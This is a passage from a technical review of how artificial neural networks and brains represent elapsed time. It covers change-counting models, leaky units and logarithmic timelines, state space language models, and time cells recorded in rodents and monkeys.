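AlexNet itself keeps no record of earlier frames. The step that compares frames stores the previous frame's activity, the threshold carries information about the time since the last counted change, and the counters keep the totals. If every frame differed from the last by exactly 20, the example layer's counter would tick every 2.3 seconds, like a pacemaker. The scene biases do not depend on a changing threshold, since constant thresholds can produce them too. Without noise, neither version could time a video of a completely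 still scene, because the count would stay at zero however long the video lasted.

The system's clearest explicit representation of duration is the regression's output in seconds. Fountas and Zakharov (2022), in *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains*, treat the counts as the system's inner sense of time and the regression as a translation into seconds. Sherman, Fountas and colleagues (2022), in *Trial-by-trial predictions of subjective time from human brain activity*, found that even a simple weighted sum of AlexNet's counts gave estimates that correlated at 0.73 with the true durations of their videos. So a later stage can read duration from the counts quite easily, but the same count can correspond to a short walk through a city or a longer stay in an office. The counts also contain almost no information about order. If the video played backwards, the distances between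 neighbouring frames would be the same but in reverse order, and the totals would be similar.

### The same method applied to brain scans

Sherman and colleagues applied the method to people's brains. Forty people watched silent 8-to-24-second videos of city and office scenes while a scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, every 0.8 seconds. The researchers counted large changes from one scan to the next in three levels of the visual cortex and fitted a regression from these counts to the videos' true durations. For comparison, they did the same with areas that process sound and touch.

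All three sets of areas predicted the true duration very well, with correlations of at least 0.93. The researchers call this result trivial because a running count of almost anything, such as births in Brazil, goes up with time. So they tested whether the counts also predicted each person's bias, which is how far an estimate was above or below that person's average for videos of the same length. For example, someone who estimates 12-second videos at 10 seconds on average, but estimates one of them at 11, has a bias of +10% for that video.

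In the preregistered analysis, only the visual cortex significantly predicted these biases. The results for the other two areas were inconclusive, so those areas may still carry such information. The analysis also did not reproduce the difference between scenes, although people's bias was about 5 percentage points higher for city scenes than for office scenes.

A second, unplanned analysis did find a difference of about 4 points in the visual cortex and none in the other areas. The planned analysis added up the size of the change at every point in a region, while the second let increases and decreases cancel, leaving only the change in the region's total activity. If activity at two points goes from (2, 5) to (5, 2), the first measure gives 6 and the second gives 0. Because the second measure can be zero even when the pattern of activity changes completely, it is a rather poor measure of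 change in what someone perceives, even though it matched people's judgements better.

In *Brain regions beyond the visual cortex are relevant to subjective time prediction*, Almeida de Souza and Garrido Salmon (2026) used this second measure to reanalyse the scans of 38 of the participants. Counts from the visual cortex again predicted people's biases, but so did counts from networks involved in attention and movement. All the correlations were weak. The visual cortex still showed by far the largest difference between city and office scenes.

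These studies show that brain activity contains information related to how long a video seems, but not that the brain counts changes to judge duration. The researchers' software compared the scans, applied the threshold and kept the count. If the brain uses the same method, it must store a running total itself, and the scans do not show where.

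## How can recurrence and decaying activity encode elapsed time?

A recurrent network can keep time without a moving gaze or a treadmill because its activity can hold a trace of an event. The simplest trace is activity that fades at a steady rate.

Suppose a beep sets a unit's activity to A, and a connection from the unit to itself then returns slightly less than its current activity at every step. After t seconds without further input, the activity is

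x(t) = A e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the unit's time constant. If τ is 1 second and the network runs in steps of 100 milliseconds, the self-connection has a weight of e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Engineers call this a leaky unit.

### Age and strength

If every beep sets the unit to the same value A, a later stage can compute the time since the beep from the unit's reading x as t = τ ln(A/x). But if beeps vary in strength, the same reading could correspond to many elapsed times. With τ = 1 second, a reading of 0.5 could mean that a beep of strength 1 sounded 0.69 seconds ago, or that a beep of strength 0.6 sounded 0.18 seconds ago.

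Tiganj, Hasselmo and Howard (2014), in *A Simple Biophysically Plausible Model for Long Time Constants in Single Neurons*, describe a similar problem with repetition. Suppose someone hears the word "table" twice, five seconds apart. If a fading neuron does not respond to the repetition, it carries no information about it. If the neuron returns to its starting level, it loses information about the first presentation. If it adds the new response to what remains of the old one, its firing rate will at some later moment be the same as it would be 2.5 seconds after a single presentation.

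Adding a unit with a different time constant removes the confusion between age and strength, at least for a single event. Let the beep drive two units equally, one with τ = 1 second and one with τ = 4 seconds. Dividing the fast unit's activity by the slow unit's gives

x_fast / x_slow = A e^(−t) / A e^(−t/4) = e^(−0.75t),

and A has cancelled out. After 2 seconds, a beep of strength 1 leaves activities of 0.135 and 0.607, while a beep of strength 0.6 leaves 0.081 and 0.364. The ratio is 0.223 in both cases, and only t = 2 seconds gives that ratio. A later stage could then work back to A as well.

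The ratio is reliable only while both units' activity is well above the noise. If noise adds 0.01 to the fast unit 2 seconds after a beep of strength 1, the calculated age is 1.9 seconds. After 6 seconds, the same noise gives a calculated age of 3.8 seconds, because the fast unit's activity has fallen to about 0.002. At delays much shorter than a second, neither unit has faded much, so their activities barely differ. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (Howard, 2022) explains that comparing two units is informative mainly about events whose ages lie between the units' time constants.

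A second beep also makes the calculation wrong. Two beeps of strength 1, one second and five seconds ago, produce the same pair of activities as a single beep of strength 1.5 about 1.4 seconds ago. Two events have two ages and two strengths, so a network needs at least four units with different time constants to recover all four values.

### Reading order from strength

A network can judge the order of two events simply by comparing the strength of their traces. Suppose a beep sets one unit's activity to 1, and 300 milliseconds later a boop does the same to another unit. If both units have a time constant of 1 second, the beep's trace has fallen to 0.74 when the boop arrives. A third unit that subtracts the beep's trace from the boop's gets a positive result, which means the boop came later. Both traces then shrink in the same proportion, so the sign stays correct until noise hides the difference.

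The method fails if the beep was more than 1.35 times as strong as the boop. For example, a beep of strength 1.5 still has a trace of 1.11 when the boop sounds, so the beep appears to be the more recent sound. Waiting doesn't help, because the ratio between the traces never changes.

Psychologists have considered the same method as an account of memory. DuBrow and Davachi (2017), in *Distinct neural mechanisms for remembering when an event occurred*, discuss a brain-imaging study that found evidence that people use the strength of remembered items to judge which of two objects they saw more recently. *Distributed interactive brain circuits for object-in-place memory* cites a finding that rats could distinguish two objects they had encountered an hour apart, even after a further 24 hours. If the memory traces decayed with a time constant of 24 hours, they would be at about 0.37 and 0.35 of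 their initial strength, so the rats would have to detect a very small difference.

Howard objects that a memory can also be strong because a person paid more attention or met the item several times. If people judged a memory's age by its strength alone, repeated events should seem recent. But *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events* reports that people dated the first occurrence of repeated events too early. The bias also appeared when the test covered a whole week. Strength may still contribute to such judgements, but people seem to have other information about time as well.

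### From many decay rates to a timeline

Shankar and Howard (2012), in *Optimally fuzzy temporal memory*, worked out how a large set of leaky units can record what happened when. Let s be a unit's decay rate, 1/τ, let F(s) be its activity, and let f be the input. Every unit follows the rule

dF/dt = −sF + f.

At each instant, the unit loses activity in proportion to s and gains the current input. It needs no record of earlier inputs beyond its own activity. The result is

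F(s) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−su) f(t−u) du,

which adds up all past inputs and multiplies an input from u seconds ago by e^(−su). Mathematicians call this the Laplace transform of the past input. Different histories have different transforms, so if a network had a unit for every decay rate and no noise, the units' activities would determine the entire past.

The network gets a timeline from these activities by comparing units with neighbouring decay rates. In the earlier example, subtracting the fast unit's activity from the slow unit's gives e^(−t/4) − e^(−t) at t seconds after a beep of strength 1. The difference is zero when the beep sounds, because both units start at the same level. It grows as the fast unit fades, peaks after 1.85 seconds, and then shrinks as the slow unit fades too. A unit that computes this difference therefore responds most strongly 1.85 seconds after a beep.

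Shankar and Howard use a more general version of this comparison, which Post published in 1930:

f̃(τ*) = ((−1)^k / k!) s^(k+1) dᵏF/dsᵏ, where s = k/τ*.

Here f̃ is the activity of an output unit and τ* is the delay at which it responds most strongly. The k-th derivative measures how activity changes from one decay rate to the next, with the comparison repeated k times. A network can approximate this derivative by combining the activity of neighbouring leaky units with fixed positive and negative weights. After a beep, the output units become active one after another, each at its own delay. Brain recordings show some cells that resemble the leaky units and others that resemble the output units, as the next section describes.

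### Where time becomes explicit

The inversion turns an implicit code for time into an explicit timeline. In the leaky units, a beep's age and strength both affect every unit's activity, whereas in the output units, age determines which units are active and strength determines how active they are. A stage that has to respond two seconds after a beep can simply connect to the output unit for two seconds. If the network uses that unit's activity this way, the activity can stand for "a beep two seconds ago".

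However, the inversion is linear and adds no information, because each output is a fixed weighted sum of the leaky units' activities. A later stage could compute the same sum directly from the leaky units. Even with the timeline, converting the peak's position into seconds, regardless of the beep's strength, takes a nonlinear step such as finding the most active unit.

The inversion can still matter for learning. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, trained agents with this kind of memory to distinguish long intervals from short ones. When they removed the inversion and used the leaky units' activity directly, the agents learned the task less well.

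### Why distant times blur together

Apart from its overall height, an output unit's response to a beep t seconds ago depends only on the ratio t/τ*. The response of a unit that peaks at 10 seconds is therefore that of a unit that peaks at 1 second, stretched tenfold in time. With k = 8, the standard deviation of the response is 0.375 seconds for the 1-second unit and 3.75 seconds for the 10-second unit.

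This happens because only the slow leaky units still carry information about an old event. Ten seconds after a beep, the fast units have gone silent, and the units still active take a long time to change noticeably. In one of Shankar and Howard's examples, inputs 7 and 23 steps ago produce two separate peaks on the timeline. A hundred steps later, the same inputs would be 107 and 123 steps old, and their peaks would merge.

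Goldman's feedforward chain, in which each stage passes activity to the next, produces responses with the same mathematical shape but less spread in time at long delays. If each stage has a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the response that peaks at 10 seconds has a standard deviation of only 1 second, but the chain needs 101 stages to produce it.

A larger k makes the timeline sharper but also amplifies noise, because the network repeatedly subtracts activities that are nearly equal. If the time constants are 10% apart and k = 2, then by Shankar and Howard's formula, noise in the leaky units equal to 0.3% of a beep's strength would match the beep's signal on the timeline. The noise needed falls to about 0.0004% when k = 8.

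Howard notes that estimates of k from real neurons can be high, so brains are unlikely to use this exact method. He encourages readers to take the equations "seriously, but not literally". *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (Howard, Esfahani and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more robust alternative, in which connections among the output units keep a bump of activity in shape as it moves along the timeline.

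### What logarithmic spacing buys

Because the blur grows with delay, units for 100 and 101 seconds would carry almost the same information. Shankar and Howard therefore make each preferred delay a fixed multiple of the one before it, which spaces the delays evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each delay is double the previous one, 11 output units cover delays from 1 to 1,024 steps. An input window would need 1,025 slots to reach as far back, but it would preserve every step exactly.

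This trade is worthwhile when the distant past is still useful for prediction, as it is in many natural signals. For one such signal, Shankar and Howard calculated that a window of 100 slots holds 4.5% of the past information that helps predict the next value, while a memory of 100 averages over progressively longer stretches of the past holds 28%. That memory is an idealisation, because a network cannot update an average over, say, steps 64 to 128 without the individual values that the average discards. Leaky units can update without those values, but their responses overlap.

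Logarithmic spacing also turns a change in a pattern's speed into a shift in which units respond. Suppose the output units have preferred delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Beeps that occurred 1, 2 and 4 steps ago mainly activate the units for those delays. If the same pattern plays at half speed, the beeps occurred 2, 4 and 8 steps ago, and each peak moves to the next unit. A network that applies the same detector at every position can then recognise the pattern at either speed.

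### Where slow decay could come from

To remember events for minutes, a network needs some units with time constants of minutes, but many processes in neurons are over within a few hundred milliseconds. One solution is a recurrent loop. If a group of neurons would fade with a time constant τ₀ on its own, and its connections return a fraction w of its activity, its time constant becomes

τ = τ₀ / (1 − w).

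With τ₀ = 100 milliseconds, a w of 0.9 gives a time constant of 1 second and a w of 0.99 gives 10 seconds. The value of w has to be very precise, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the time constant, and at w = 1 the activity never fades.

Feedback can also occur inside a single neuron. In Tiganj and colleagues' model, a stimulus makes the neuron fire, which lets calcium in. The calcium opens channels that admit a current, which slowly brings the neuron to fire again. Each spike lets in more calcium, and the cell pumps calcium out between spikes. If the cell removes more than each spike brings in, the calcium level falls, but much more slowly than it would without the spikes, and the firing rate falls with it. In simulations, the firing rate decayed roughly exponentially, with time constants of up to minutes. Very long time constants require a fine balance here too, because the spikes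 must replace almost all the calcium the cell removes.

Experiments on slices of brain tissue support part of this account. Neurons in several brain regions kept firing after a stimulus even when experimenters had blocked the synapses, so the activity did not depend on a loop between cells. The firing of some neurons in slices also decayed slowly. But these experiments do not show that a living animal uses the decay to tell time, and recurrent loops may also contribute.

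In either case, the activity tracks time only if it decays at a steady rate. *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (2018) describes a version in which another signal speeds up or slows down the decay of all the units together. If that signal is an animal's running speed, the units fade with the distance the animal has covered since an event and stop fading when it stands still.

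### Legendre memories and state space models

Engineers have developed similar memories that compress a signal's past into a few numbers. The Legendre memory unit, which Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith introduced in 2019, fits a polynomial curve to the last θ seconds of input and stores the curve's coefficients in recurrent units. The first coefficient captures the input's average level, the second adds an upward or downward slope, and further coefficients add finer detail.

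*Natively neuromorphic LMU architecture for encoding-free SNN-based HAR on commercial edge devices* (2024) gives the formula for recovering the input from θ′ seconds ago:

u(t−θ′) ≈ Σ Pᵢ(θ′/θ) mᵢ(t),

where mᵢ are the activities of the recurrent units and Pᵢ are Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves. As with the leaky units, a fixed weighted sum of the current activities is enough to recover what happened at a given delay. The recovery is only approximate because a perfect delay for an arbitrary signal would require infinite memory, as *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021) explains. Unlike a set of leaky units with logarithmic spacing, the Legendre memory unit treats all delays up to θ as equally important and has no place for anything older.

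*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) derived the Legendre memory unit from a more general method. A designer chooses how much weight to give each moment of the past, and the method gives a rule for updating the best polynomial fit to the past input. Equal weight on the last θ seconds gives the Legendre memory unit, while exponentially declining weight gives an ordinary leaky unit if the memory has just one coefficient.

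Gu and colleagues also designed a memory that gives equal weight to everything since the start of the input, so its window grows with time. With one coefficient, this memory is a running average. It has no built-in time scale, and in a test of classifying trajectories with unfamiliar time scales and missing data, its accuracy was 25–40% higher than that of the networks they compared it with. But the coefficients alone do not give elapsed time in seconds. A beep halfway through a 10-second recording leaves the same coefficients as a beep twice as long halfway through a 20-second recording, so a later stage would also need the total duration.

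This work led to state space models, a family of recurrent networks now common in language modelling. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) describes how later versions simplified HiPPO's equations so that each unit decays independently, which again gives a set of leaky units with different time constants. In a state space model called Mamba, the current input also affects how quickly the units decay. The amount of activity left from a word therefore depends on which words followed it as well as how many, so it is an unreliable measure of elapsed time.

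### Recent networks with logarithmic memory

Trained networks can end up with poorly spaced time constants. Cao found that most time constants in trained Mamba-2 models were short and close together. Cao proved that logarithmic spacing is optimal for signals whose correlations weaken as a power of distance, as they roughly do in text. Cao then built models with this spacing and let their slower time constants lengthen as the text went on.

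In one test, models had to retrieve a sentence or other item hidden in a long text. Average scores rose from 6.3% to 18.8% for a Mamba-2 model with 180 million parameters and from 24.4% to 28.0% for a version with 440 million, but fell from 25.5% to 25.1% for RWKV-7, another recurrent language model.

*DAMI* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the spacing separately in five kinds of recurrent language model, each with about 100 million parameters. The researchers set the time constants before training, from 1 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). This choice matters because training often leaves the initial pattern largely in place. In one architecture, the starting and final values of the parameters that control decay had correlations of at least 0.87. The full DAMI method also uses a sample of real inputs to make the units decay at the intended rates, and adjusts how strongly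 the decay reacts to the input in each layer. The table gives average accuracy on a similar retrieval test.

| Model | Usual starting values | Logarithmic spacing | Full DAMI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.4% | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| KDA | 26.4% | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| GDN2 | 30.3% | 33.5% | 43.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.0% | 13.7% | 24.4% |
| RWKV-7 | 23.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |

Spacing helped four of the five models, but most of the improvement in those four came from the other adjustments. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The test also measures only whether a model can retrieve an item, which it could do without representing when the item appeared.

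Kabir and colleagues tested timing more directly with an agent that travelled along a simulated track for one of six intervals, then had to turn one way if the interval was short and the other way if it was long. The agent's memory had eight logarithmically spaced delays, from 1 to 1,000 steps. Agents with this memory learned at about the same speed whether the intervals lasted 30 to 48 steps or 300 to 480. Agents with an LSTM did not learn this version of the task, and in simpler tasks their learning speed depended on how long the intervals were.

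In a simplified version of the interval task, Kabir and colleagues gave their agents a detector that covered every position on the timeline and kept only its strongest response. After training at one time scale, these agents performed perfectly when everything took two or four times as long, while agents with an ordinary recurrent network failed.

Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, trained networks to classify sequences from an artificial language. Three symbols formed a word, three words formed a sentence, and so on, up to sequences of 81 symbols. An ordinary linear recurrent network learned the task at the training speed but did worse as soon as the speed changed. A network with logarithmically spaced decay rates classified sequences perfectly even when they were up to 729 times slower, and it had less than 0.05%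 as many trainable weights.

This network learned its own weights for reading out the leaky units instead of using Post's formula. It had to use the same pattern of weights across all decay rates, and the weights in that pattern had to sum to zero. It still developed output units that became active at successive delays, so this kind of timeline does not require an exact inversion.

Both networks recognise a pattern at any speed, but their output does not measure its duration. They keep the strongest response and discard its position on the timeline, so the output is the same for a fast sequence as for a slow one. The timeline itself still carries information about how long ago each part of the pattern occurred.

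### A matching timeline for the future

Howard and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain also has a set of units for events it expects. If a reward is due in T seconds, one of these units with decay rate s has activity e^(−sT). A unit with the same decay rate in the memory for the past has this activity T seconds after an event. As the reward gets closer, T shrinks and the activity grows, so each time step of length Δt multiplies it by e^(sΔt) instead of the e^(−sΔt) used for the past.

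The memory of the past provides the starting values. Suppose a reward comes 5 seconds after a light. When the reward arrives, the light's trace in a unit with a time constant of 5 seconds has fallen to 0.37. The network gradually learns this value as the strength of a connection from the light to the reward, and learns a corresponding value for every other decay rate. When the light next flashes, these connections set the starting activity of the reward's units. The 5-second unit starts at 0.37 and rises to 1 when the reward is due, so its activity encodes the time remaining.

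The same learning rule can handle uncertain timing. If a reward has a 40% chance of coming after 2 seconds and a 60% chance of coming after 6, as in the earlier example, the connection for each decay rate s settles around 0.4e^(−2s) + 0.6e^(−6s). This is the Laplace transform of the whole probability distribution, not just of the average wait.

Growing activity magnifies errors. Over 5 seconds, the activity of a unit with a time constant of 1 second has to grow 148-fold, so an error of 0.01 at the start becomes an error of 1.48, when the correct final value is 1. Howard and colleagues suggest a network whose connections preserve the shape of the activity pattern as it moves. But that design allows only one expected time for each event, so it could not represent a prediction that a reward will come after either 2 or 6 seconds.

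*Neural mechanism to simulate a scale-invariant future timeline* (2015) proposed a way to predict the future from the memory of the past alone. Multiplying each leaky unit's activity by e^(−sδ) gives the memory's state δ seconds from now if no new input arrives. The network can then use what it has learned about that state to predict what will happen at that moment. Because this calculation only shrinks the activity, it doesn't amplify errors, but the network has to repeat it for each future moment it needs to predict.

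## How do trained recurrent networks and brains keep time?

A designer can build timing into a recurrent network by choosing how quickly each unit's activity decays. Most recurrent networks instead start with random weights, and training determines how their activity changes over time. Elman's simple recurrent network of 1990 was an influential early example.

### Elman's network step by step

The network has input, hidden and output units, plus one context unit for each hidden unit. The context units hold a copy of the previous hidden state. At each step:

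1. The input units receive the current item. The context units still hold the last hidden state, or 0.5 each at the very start.
2. The input and context units together activate the hidden units.
3. The hidden units activate the output units, which give a prediction of the next item.
4. During training, the learning algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next item and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.
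5. Fixed connections of weight 1 copy the new hidden state into the context units.

Elman first tested the network on a temporal version of exclusive-or, a function of two bits that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. He made a stream of 3,000 bits by repeatedly choosing two bits at random and appending their exclusive-or. For example, 1, 0 is followed by 1, and 0, 0 is followed by 0. A network with two hidden units received one bit at a time and had to predict the next, although only every third bit is predictable.

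Suppose a 1 arrives and then a 0. The 0 alone doesn't determine the next bit. In Elman's network, the context units hold the hidden state that the 1 produced, so the 0 leads to a different hidden state than it would after another 0. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error was low at every third bit and high at the others. One hidden unit was strongly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated.

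The hidden state also had to carry the current bit forward for the next comparison. It therefore held information about order, because it distinguished 1-then-0 from 0-then-1. But the network had not learned where each group of three bits began. It predicted the exclusive-or of the last two bits at every step, even when the next bit was random.

Elman's syllable task required something closer to timing. The network could predict when the run of u's in "guuu" would end, so its hidden state must have differed from one "u" to the next.

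### Keeping what happened but losing when

The hidden state of a network with two hidden units can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one axis for each unit's activity. As the activity changes, the point traces a path. With 256 hidden units, the state is still a point, but in a space with 256 axes. Researchers call the space of possible activity patterns the state space.

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in unless new input arrives. It works well for memory but poorly for timing, because the state doesn't change as time passes. In the earlier example, a beep switches a unit on and a loop keeps it on, so the unit's activity shows that the beep happened but not how long ago.

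Like a fading unit, the network carries information about elapsed time as it settles, but only until the remaining change is too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Low dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding* (2018), Cueva, Saez and colleagues looked for fixed points in neural recordings from monkeys. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activity at two moments after an event. If the activity has settled at a fixed point by then, the classifier's accuracy is at chance, 50%.

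In one task, monkeys saw one of two pictures and then waited 1.5 seconds for a possible reward. In all three brain areas studied, the classifier was almost perfect for about half a second after the picture disappeared, then fell close to chance. The activity still showed whether a reward was due, so noise could not explain the drop. A recurrent network trained on the same task behaved similarly.

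But a short delay can hide slow changes. In another task, monkeys compared two vibrations 3 or 6 seconds apart. Activity in the prefrontal cortex again looked constant within any half-second, but the classifier could distinguish moments more than a second apart. The monkeys did not need to track time to compare the vibrations, though doing so could help them prepare for the second one. When Cueva and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to compare the vibrations, it used fixed points. It developed slowly changing activity only when they also trained it to anticipate the second vibration.

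The researchers could decode time more precisely in two further tasks, which required monkeys to measure an interval. In every task where time could be decoded, the information came mainly from ramps, which are steady rises or falls in firing rate. When the researchers subtracted each neuron's straight-line trend, decoding accuracy fell almost to chance.

A network with random recurrent connections can keep time without ramps if it goes through the same complicated series of states after every event. Cueva and colleagues simulated such a network and could still decode time after removing linear trends from its activity. But a classifier trained to identify the stimulus from the network's activity at a few moments failed at other moments, whereas the same method still worked on the monkeys' neural activity. If activity changes along a simple ramp, a later stage can use the same weights throughout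 the delay to identify the stimulus.

Networks can also hold a memory without their activity settling completely. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained thousands of recurrent networks on a memory task and found four mechanisms for holding the memory. In a common one, the memory was held by activity that changed slowly along a path instead of staying at a fixed point.

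### Measuring an interval and reproducing it

Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks of 256 units to reproduce the interval between two pulses, which ranged from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds. After a delay of variable length, a "go" signal arrived, and the network had to respond after the same interval.

The networks used a different method at each stage. The first pulse sent the hidden state along almost the same path every time, and the longer the interval, the further the state had travelled when the second pulse arrived. The state's position on the path therefore gave the elapsed time.

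During the delay, the network's state slowed down and approached a line of nearly fixed points. Its position along this line was proportional to the measured interval, and most units' activity either rose or fell steadily with the interval. The network could therefore remember an interval of 900 milliseconds in much the same way that it might remember a sound.

After the "go" signal, the network's state followed similar paths for all intervals but at different speeds. Bi and Zhou note that activity in the medial frontal cortex of monkeys also changes speed in this way. To respond after 600 milliseconds, the network's state must travel about twice as fast as it does to respond after 1,200. Halfway along the path, 300 milliseconds have passed in the first case and 600 in the second, so the position represents the fraction of the interval that has passed. A later stage would also need the speed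 or the remembered interval to work out the time in milliseconds.

In another task, the network also had to respond at the location of the first pulse. Time and location changed the network's state in nearly perpendicular directions, so a stage that reads one can ignore the other. Bi and Zhou trained a decoder to read elapsed time for one location, and it also performed better than chance at other locations.

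### Sequences of briefly active units

Some networks keep time with units that become active one after another. In *Encoding Time in Feedforward Trajectories of a Recurrent Neural Network Model*, Hardy and Buonomano (2018) trained a network of 1,200 units to produce a five-second sequence after a 50-millisecond input. A later processing stage could determine the elapsed time by detecting which units were active.

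Hardy and Buonomano trained the units of a recurrent network to fire in sequence. The resulting activity resembles that of a feedforward chain, but the network had connections in both directions. Active units most strongly excited the units just ahead of them, while inhibition restrained the others. One network could learn ten different one-second sequences, each involving all of its units, but performed much worse with twenty. These results show that recurrent networks can produce such sequences, but not that they would do so if trained only on a timing task.

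Bi and Zhou's networks did develop sequences without such instructions. Their activity could be described equally well as a sequence of active units or as a path through state space, since any change in activity over time traces a path. A ramp traces a straight path, while a sequence traces one that keeps turning as new units become active.

*Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* (Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano, 2022) compared how networks produce intervals of 3 and 6 seconds. If a network scales its activity to the length of the interval, a unit that peaks 2 seconds into the shorter interval peaks 4 seconds into the longer one. If the network uses absolute time, the unit peaks at 2 seconds in both. If it uses a separate pattern for each interval, the unit's two peak times are unrelated.

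The researchers trained 20 networks with a continuous signal whose level indicated the interval, and 20 more to produce the same outputs after one of two brief cues. The networks with a continuous signal contained mostly scaling units, and they produced intermediate intervals when given intermediate signals. The networks with brief cues contained more units with separate patterns for the two intervals. When given a mixture of the two cues, they usually responded near 3 or 6 seconds rather than in between. However, they kept time more precisely than the networks with a continuous signal when the researchers added noise.

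An animal might therefore scale its activity in one experiment and not in another simply because the experimenters signalled the intervals differently.

### Time cells in networks that don't need them

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, applied neuroscientists' tests for time cells and ramping cells to artificial agents. Each agent had 128 recurrent units. In a timing task, the agents judged which of two stimuli lasted longer. In another task, which did not require timing, they remembered which of two stimuli had appeared and chose the other one after a delay.

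Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks, although the timing task produced more ramping cells. Even before training, almost every unit passed the test for time cells, but none passed the test for ramping cells. After an event, activity in a random recurrent network changes in a repeatable way, which can be enough to make a unit look like a time cell.

The ramps in the memory task may have come from learning to predict reward. The agents learned to estimate the value of their situation, in which a future reward counts for less the further away it is. If each step of delay reduces the value by 10%, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35 now. The value rises to 1 as the reward approaches, so a network that estimates it needs activity that changes with the remaining time. When the researchers gave agents one recurrent network for estimating value and another for choosing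 actions, ramping cells appeared in the first but rarely in the second. The value estimate guides training, but a trained agent doesn't need it to choose an action.

Lin and colleagues then set the activity of time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units to zero, and performance fell by similar amounts in each case. But about 92% of all units carried significant information about the combination of stimulus and time, so most randomly chosen units would carry it too. The comparison is therefore not a very sensitive test of whether the agents used their time signals.

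In a different test, the researchers removed units only from the later layers' input and left the recurrent activity unchanged. They had to remove many more units this way to reduce performance, which suggests that the units mattered largely because they affected one another.

A decoder could read elapsed time from an agent's activity equally well whether or not the agent then judged the durations correctly. Lin and colleagues compare this to a study of rats in which ramping activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, was also dissociated from judgements of duration. The decoding result suggests that poor tracking of time did not cause the agent's errors. It does not suggest that the agent ignored its time signal, because an agent could track both durations accurately and still misremember the first or compare them incorrectly.

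### An agent that marks every fourth frame

In 2025, Pednekar and colleagues trained an agent to mark a fixed interval repeatedly. The agent watched 20 video frames and earned a reward for choosing an action called "Interval" on every fourth frame. Most of its 256 LSTM units developed a four-frame rhythm, and the units with the strongest connections to the "Interval" action had especially large peaks. Agents trained on intervals of two, three or five frames developed matching rhythms.

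The trained agent earned the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames. But agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random frames did not learn the task. Coherent video seems to have helped the agent develop its clock, although it no longer needed the video once trained.

Pednekar and colleagues compare the agent to the striatal beat frequency model of timing in the brain. In that model, cortical neurons oscillate at different rates, and an event makes them start together. Striatal neurons learn to respond to the combination of oscillations that occurs at the right time. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity is loose. The agent's units take on the rhythm of the target interval, whereas the oscillations in the striatal model keep their own rates.

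The rhythm itself is unsurprising, since on a blank video the agent can use only its hidden state to time its actions. Because the rhythm repeats, it can show how many frames have passed since the last mark but not since the video began.

### Recordings of single neurons

Neuroscientists have found time cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In rats, these neurons fire one after another during a delay. Sarkar and Howard cite evidence that the sequences can last for minutes. In some experiments, the order of firing depended on what the animal had to remember, so the cells carried information about both what happened and when. But Lin and colleagues cite one experiment in which the sequences did not distinguish between trial types and another in which they appeared without a memory task.

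Time cells also occur in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus. *Medial entorhinal cortex plays a specialized role in learning* (Bigus, Lee et al., 2023) links this region to learning flexible interval timing, in which the right response depends on context.

Temporal context cells respond soon after an event and then gradually return to their usual firing rate, much like leaky units. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* describes recordings from the entorhinal cortex of rodents and monkeys. Some neurons changed their firing rate with time constants of up to several minutes as rodents explored. In monkeys looking at images, firing rates decayed with time constants from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds.

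Cao, Bright and Howard (2024), in *Ramping cells in the rodent medial prefrontal cortex encode time*, analysed recordings of 1,766 neurons from three gerbils. The animals experienced an interval of 3 to 7.5 seconds and then reproduced it by running on a treadmill. During the run, the firing of 331 neurons peaked near the start and then decayed. Another 391 became more active as the end approached. Both groups had a wide, continuous range of time constants.

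The researchers compared two descriptions of these 722 neurons. In one, a neuron's activity rises and falls in a symmetrical bump, roughly like a time cell's. In the other, it changes exponentially, like a leaky unit's activity or its mirror image. The exponential description fit 647 of the neurons better. However, the gerbils ran throughout the interval, so some neurons may have responded to distance or effort instead of time.

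### Evidence for logarithmic spacing

If time cells are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as many should peak between 1 and 2 seconds after an event as between 2 and 4 or between 4 and 8. Cells that peak later should also stay active for proportionally longer. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reports logarithmic spacing for time cells, and Sarkar and Howard describe the same spacing. The evidence is less specific for temporal context cells. Cao and colleagues report that short time constants are more common and that long ones form a gradual tail, but other distributions could also produce this pattern.

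People's judgements of time fit a logarithmic scale too. Howard's *Memory for time* reviews experiments in which people's estimates of how long ago they had encountered an item rose with the logarithm of the actual time. When people had to choose the more recent of two items from a short list, their response time depended on the age of the more recent one, as if they were searching backwards from the present. Response time grew less than proportionally with that item's age, as it would if each step of the search covered a longer stretch of the past than the one before.

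Compression alone does not show that the brain has a set of leaky units with logarithmically spaced decay rates. Lin and colleagues' agents also had more units that peaked early in a delay than late, and the units that peaked later stayed active longer. Nobody had built logarithmic spacing into these agents or trained them to develop it.

### Decaying responses and memory for order

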